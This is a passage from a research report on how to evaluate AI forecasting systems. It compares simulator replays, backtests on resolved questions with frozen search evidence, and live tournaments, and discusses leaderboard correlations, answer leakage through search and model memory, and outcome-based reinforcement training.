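The answer depends on the assumed noise and the spread of the forecasters' true scores. The superforecasters' interval against the market implied noise of about 0.065 per question, which would raise the two tournament correlations to 0.84 and 0.98. If the true scores had a standard deviation of only 0.003, with the noise still at 0.092, the correlations would be 0.31 and 0.72. A simulation looks most attractive when true scores are this close, because real outcomes can hardly separate the systems, but carry-over is also likely to be weakest among similar systems.

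### How much skill carries over

Lee and colleagues combined each model's results on all nine of their simulated question sets into one score. They compared these scores with three real-world leaderboards: Metaculus's FutureEval model leaderboard, ForecastBench, and Prophet Arena, which scores models on more than 1,300 resolved events from the prediction market Kalshi. The table gives rank correlations with 95% intervals.

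| Leaderboard | Models | Simulator score | Epoch Capabilities Index | Simulator score, after removing the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 18 | 0.90 (0.71 to 0.96) | 0.89 | 0.59 (−0.04 to 0.88) |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.00) | 0.74 | 0.67 (−0.47 to 1.00) |
| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.37 (−0.22 to 0.81) | 0.62 | −0.25 (−0.70 to 0.49) |

On FutureEval, a general index of capability predicts the ranking about as well as the simulator does. The index is free to look up, so an evaluator should check what the simulator adds to it. The last column measures this with a partial correlation, which removes the part of each ranking that the index predicts and correlates what is left. All three intervals include zero. The simulator may capture a good deal of forecasting skill beyond general capability, or none.

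A correlation across a wide range of models also overstates how well the simulator orders similar ones. With a correlation of 0.90, the simulator score explains 0.81 of the variance in the real ranking and leaves 0.19 unexplained. Among models whose simulator scores have a third of the standard deviation, the explained variance shrinks by a factor of nine, to 0.09, while the unexplained variance stays at 0.19. The correlation falls to √(0.09/0.28), or 0.57. The original 0.90 is therefore little assurance that the simulator can order GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly, because it depends partly on both being far better than DeepSeek V3.

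A narrower range of capability may also partly explain the weak result on ForecastBench, since six of the eight most capable models have no score there. It isn't the whole reason, because even on the 14 models that both benchmarks cover, the simulator's correlation is 0.85 with FutureEval and 0.46 with ForecastBench (the interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 0.79). Lee and colleagues reported in June that the earlier, FreeCiv-only version of the simulator benchmark had a similar correlation, 0.43 over 30 models, with ForecastBench's dataset questions. Nobody has explained why the correlation is lower with ForecastBench than with FutureEval.

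Noise in the leaderboards, by contrast, makes the observed correlation understate the carry-over. If a leaderboard correlates only 0.74 with real skill, an observed correlation of 0.37 would correspond to a carry-over of 0.50. For similar models, though, I would not assume a carry-over much above the partial correlations. In the illustration, the whole simulation would be as informative as about 45 real questions if the carry-over were 0.59, and uninformative if it were zero.

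### An error that appears in games and in measles

Individual errors might carry over from simulations to real outcomes even if model rankings don't. A 75th percentile is the value that a forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of exceeding. In FreeCiv, 150 turns ahead, the replay results exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 55.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues then gave 28 models weekly counts of measles cases in US states, from seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. Twenty weeks ahead, the real counts exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 82.3% of the time overall, and more than 25% of the time for every model.

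Most of the prompts showed numbers without naming the disease, but that doesn't explain the error. On a smaller matched set, the error rate was 85.5% without labels and 91.8% when the prompts identified the disease as measles.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. The researchers kept only seasons with large enough outbreaks and used data from the complete season to set each forecast date before the peak. A forecaster who doesn't know this will be surprised on the high side more than a quarter of the time, even with perfect judgement, just as good forecasts score badly when only disasters are scored. In FreeCiv, the models hadn't seen how much such games grow after turn 60. Both rates therefore partly reflect missing information, but nobody has measured how much.

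The comparison was also exploratory. The researchers first expected an error in the lower quartiles, didn't find it in aggregate, and then found the upper-quartile error in broader checks. Within FreeCiv, forecasts of world wonders had the opposite problem, with only 8.2% of results above the 75th percentile. The measles result is a good reason to look for the same error in new real-world forecasts, but it doesn't establish a common cause.

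### Forecasting questions that have already resolved

An evaluator who needs quick results can also use real questions whose answers are already known. The system forecasts from evidence that predates the event, and the evaluator scores the forecast immediately. Because the questions are real, whether the results carry over to real forecasting should be much less of a concern than with a simulator.

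FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a set of 1,907 such questions, each with tens of thousands of web pages that the company collected before the question resolved. Testing a change to the company's agent takes hours and costs about $2,000. The agent beat the best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, by 0.010, with an interval of about ±0.003. That interval again implies noise of about 0.065 per question.

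Holding everything else fixed also shows effects that would be hidden in a live tournament. When FutureSearch moved GPT-5.5 from its own agent software to the vendor's, the score improved by 0.009 at about four times the cost. The same change made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at matched effort.

Each answer is still a single draw from the possible outcomes. A team that tests hundreds of changes on the same 1,907 outcomes will eventually keep some that improve its score on those outcomes but not its forecasts in general. FutureSearch acknowledges this risk of overfitting and treats live tournaments as the final test.

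#### Leaks through search

The larger danger is that the system finds the answer in its search results. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions, every two days until shortly before each event. After the questions settled, they repeated the searches with date filters. For up to 92% of the questions, the new results came close to stating the outcome. Date filters can fail because a page can keep its old date after its owner rewrites it, as when a preview of a game becomes a report of the score.

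Search rankings can also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018 and found the city's virology institute prominent among them, probably because today's rankings reflect what happened later.

Screening removes most leaks, but an agent that reads many pages may still see one. An audit in *OracleProto* (2026) found that 1.37% of 10,000 search results still stated a later fact after filtering. If leaks were independent, an agent that read 50 results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one. Many of those facts would be irrelevant to the question, so this is an upper estimate of how often leaks affect a forecast.

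Recording the evidence while the question is open avoids the problem but limits flexibility. Tao and colleagues' agents can read only what the recorded searches returned. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) restricts its agents to old Reddit posts. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) lets agents search freely, in an archive of 20 million news pages and on the live web. A second model, which sees neither the question nor the answer, screens each web page by date. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. This method can produce new questions for any past date that the archive covers, but the writers of some of the first 287 questions could see the outcomes.

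#### Leaks through memory

A model may also have read about the event in training. The usual check is whether it does better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorized an answer, but the check still flagged four of the five as contaminated. These four did better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score, because a model knows more about the world close to its cutoff. Memorizing answers and knowing more about the period affect the scores in similar ways, and more questions won't separate them.

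Even partial memory of the outcomes distorts the results badly. Suppose a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the actual outcome. The remaining gap is 1 − w times the original, so the Brier score falls to (1 − w)² times its original value. If the leak moves a forecast from 60% to 80% and the event happens, w is one half and the score falls from 0.16 to 0.04, a 75% improvement.

Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure leakage. Real forecasting skill should change smoothly with the date of the question, so a sudden jump in error just after a known cutoff indicates leakage near that date. Alternatively, an evaluator can measure how much the model's score changes from the earlier questions to the later ones, then subtract the same change for a second model that is too old to know any of the answers. The second model must be good enough to show the same advantage from recent knowledge.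 Using these methods, they found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that the simple check would have flagged.

Sometimes a model can infer the answer from the test date alone. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking a model in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no.

Some reports find that scores on resolved questions agree with scores on live ones, which is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. FutureSearch says its rankings track those on live questions. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar agreement, based on only one week of a live leaderboard.

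### Matching the yardstick to the purpose

Someone choosing a forecasting system should test the complete system on unresolved questions from the field where they will use it. Much of a system's performance depends on how it finds evidence, which a simulator with a fixed report doesn't test. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, changing the search service shifted the same model's Brier score by as much as 0.043, a bigger difference than they found between models. Wang and colleagues found that a model's gain from searching correlated strongly with the number of pages it read (a rank correlation of 0.83) but only weakly with its accuracy without search (0.24).

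There are often too few real outcomes to score forecasts of rare events. Distinguishing a forecast of 3% from a correct forecast of 1% takes roughly 780 independent questions by the sample-size formula, and distinguishing 0.3% from a correct 0.1% takes about 7,800. Replaying a simulation produces outcomes without waiting for real events. But a simulated meltdown follows rules that a programmer wrote, and a model's skill at forecasting it may transfer poorly to real reactors. Where a long real record exists, as for floods or equipment failures, an evaluator should use it alongside the simulation.

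Simulations have their clearest advantage on questions about interventions, because in the real world we never observe what would have happened otherwise. Randomized trials are the nearest substitute, but they measure average effects rather than the effect in a particular case. An ordinary conditional question resolves in the real world if its condition comes true, but it yields only one outcome.

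To identify the kind of error a system makes, an evaluator needs a measure that isolates it. Replays can show on a single question that an update was three times too large, but not that an agent missed a news report. In the cases where models trailed the market most on frozen evidence, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missed public information as to misreading. Wang and colleagues traced other failures to agents that trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

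### Can a model learn probabilities from single outcomes?

Developers face the same choice in training, since they can reward a model for matching either outcomes or probabilities. Suppose an event has a latent probability of 70% and a model could answer 60% or 70%. If squared error is measured against the probability, the 70% answer always scores better by 0.01. If it is measured against the outcome, the 70% answer scores 0.07 better when the event happens and 0.13 worse when it doesn't. The average advantage is still 0.01, but it takes about 84 outcomes before that average is as large as its standard error.

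Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested the difference using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, earned rewards for getting close to the answer. For a second copy, Levy treated the answer as a probability and tossed a weighted coin, so an answer of 60 became a "yes" 60% of the time. This copy saw only the result of the toss. A third copy earned rewards only for using the right format.

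After 512 examples, the first copy gave the original answer about 75% of the time and the format-only copy about 67.5%. The copies trained on coin tosses averaged 65% over repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Training on single outcomes therefore didn't help, and may have done some harm.

But the training method was partly to blame. The model gives several answers to each question, and the standard method, GRPO, divides the differences between their rewards by the standard deviation within that group. Suppose the two answers are 70% and 80%, and the true probability is 70%. If the event happens, 80% scores higher by 0.05; if it doesn't, 70% scores higher by 0.15. On average, 70% scores higher. After the division, however, both differences are the same size, and 80% scores higher seven times out of ten, so the model learns to give forecasts that are too extreme. In a note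 from October 2026, Levy writes that failing to remove this step weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training.

Later work without the division had better results. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events, with forecasts on several dates for each. On 230 later events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. (These scores add up the squared errors over all possible answers, so they are higher than those elsewhere in this report.) Part of the gain came from better searching. Putting the division back made the probabilities worse but barely changed how often the model's top choice was right, as the example above suggests. Turtel and colleagues' models also improved after training on single outcomes, so a model can learn from them, given enough questions and a suitable method.

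Single-outcome rewards can also encourage reasoning that merely rationalizes what happened, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026). Paleka and colleagues point out that training on real events also teaches the model what happened, which contaminates its forecasts of related events later in the training set.

Simulated worlds would avoid most of this by supplying measured probabilities for any number of unrelated futures. Lee and colleagues note that no one has tested whether the improvement would carry over to real questions. Until someone does, real outcomes are the safer main source of rewards, with simulated probabilities as a supplement.

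### Using both

| Purpose | Recommended yardstick | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a system to use | Unresolved real questions from the same field | Too few questions to separate similar systems |
| Rare events | Replays, plus a long real record if one exists | Simulated disasters have different causes from real ones |
| Conditional forecasts and interventions | Replays | The model may know the game's rules and not the real mechanism |
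| Finding the type of error | Replays for errors in probabilities, frozen evidence for errors in research | Missing information can look like bad judgement |
| Fast development | Resolved questions with frozen evidence | Leaked answers, and tuning to the same outcomes |
| Training | Real outcomes, with simulated probabilities as a supplement | The model may learn the simulator instead of forecasting |

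An evaluator can also combine a simulation and a tournament in one estimate. The first step is to take models that have both kinds of score and fit a line that predicts the real score from the simulated one. For a new model, the evaluator then averages the line's prediction with the model's own score on n real questions, giving the real score a weight of

n/(n + 0.092²/v),

where v is the variance in true real-world skill that the line leaves unexplained. With a carry-over of 0.7 and the other inputs from the illustration, v is 0.01² × (1 − 0.7²), or 0.000051. The real score gets 38% of the weight after 100 questions and 86% after 1,000.

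If the simulation's errors are independent of the luck in the tournament, using the simulation is equivalent to adding more real questions. At a carry-over of 0.7 it is worth 81 questions, so combining it with a 100-question tournament is as informative as a 181-question tournament, and the combined score's correlation with real skill is 0.83 instead of 0.74. If the tournament already has 1,000 questions, the simulation adds almost no information.

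The gain depends on knowing the carry-over. If the evaluator assumes a carry-over of 0.7 when it is actually zero, the combined estimate for 100 questions has a correlation of only 0.56, compared with 0.74 from the tournament alone. Because each leaderboard has fewer than twenty models and the intervals above are wide, an evaluator comparing similar systems should assume a low carry-over and rely mainly on the real questions.
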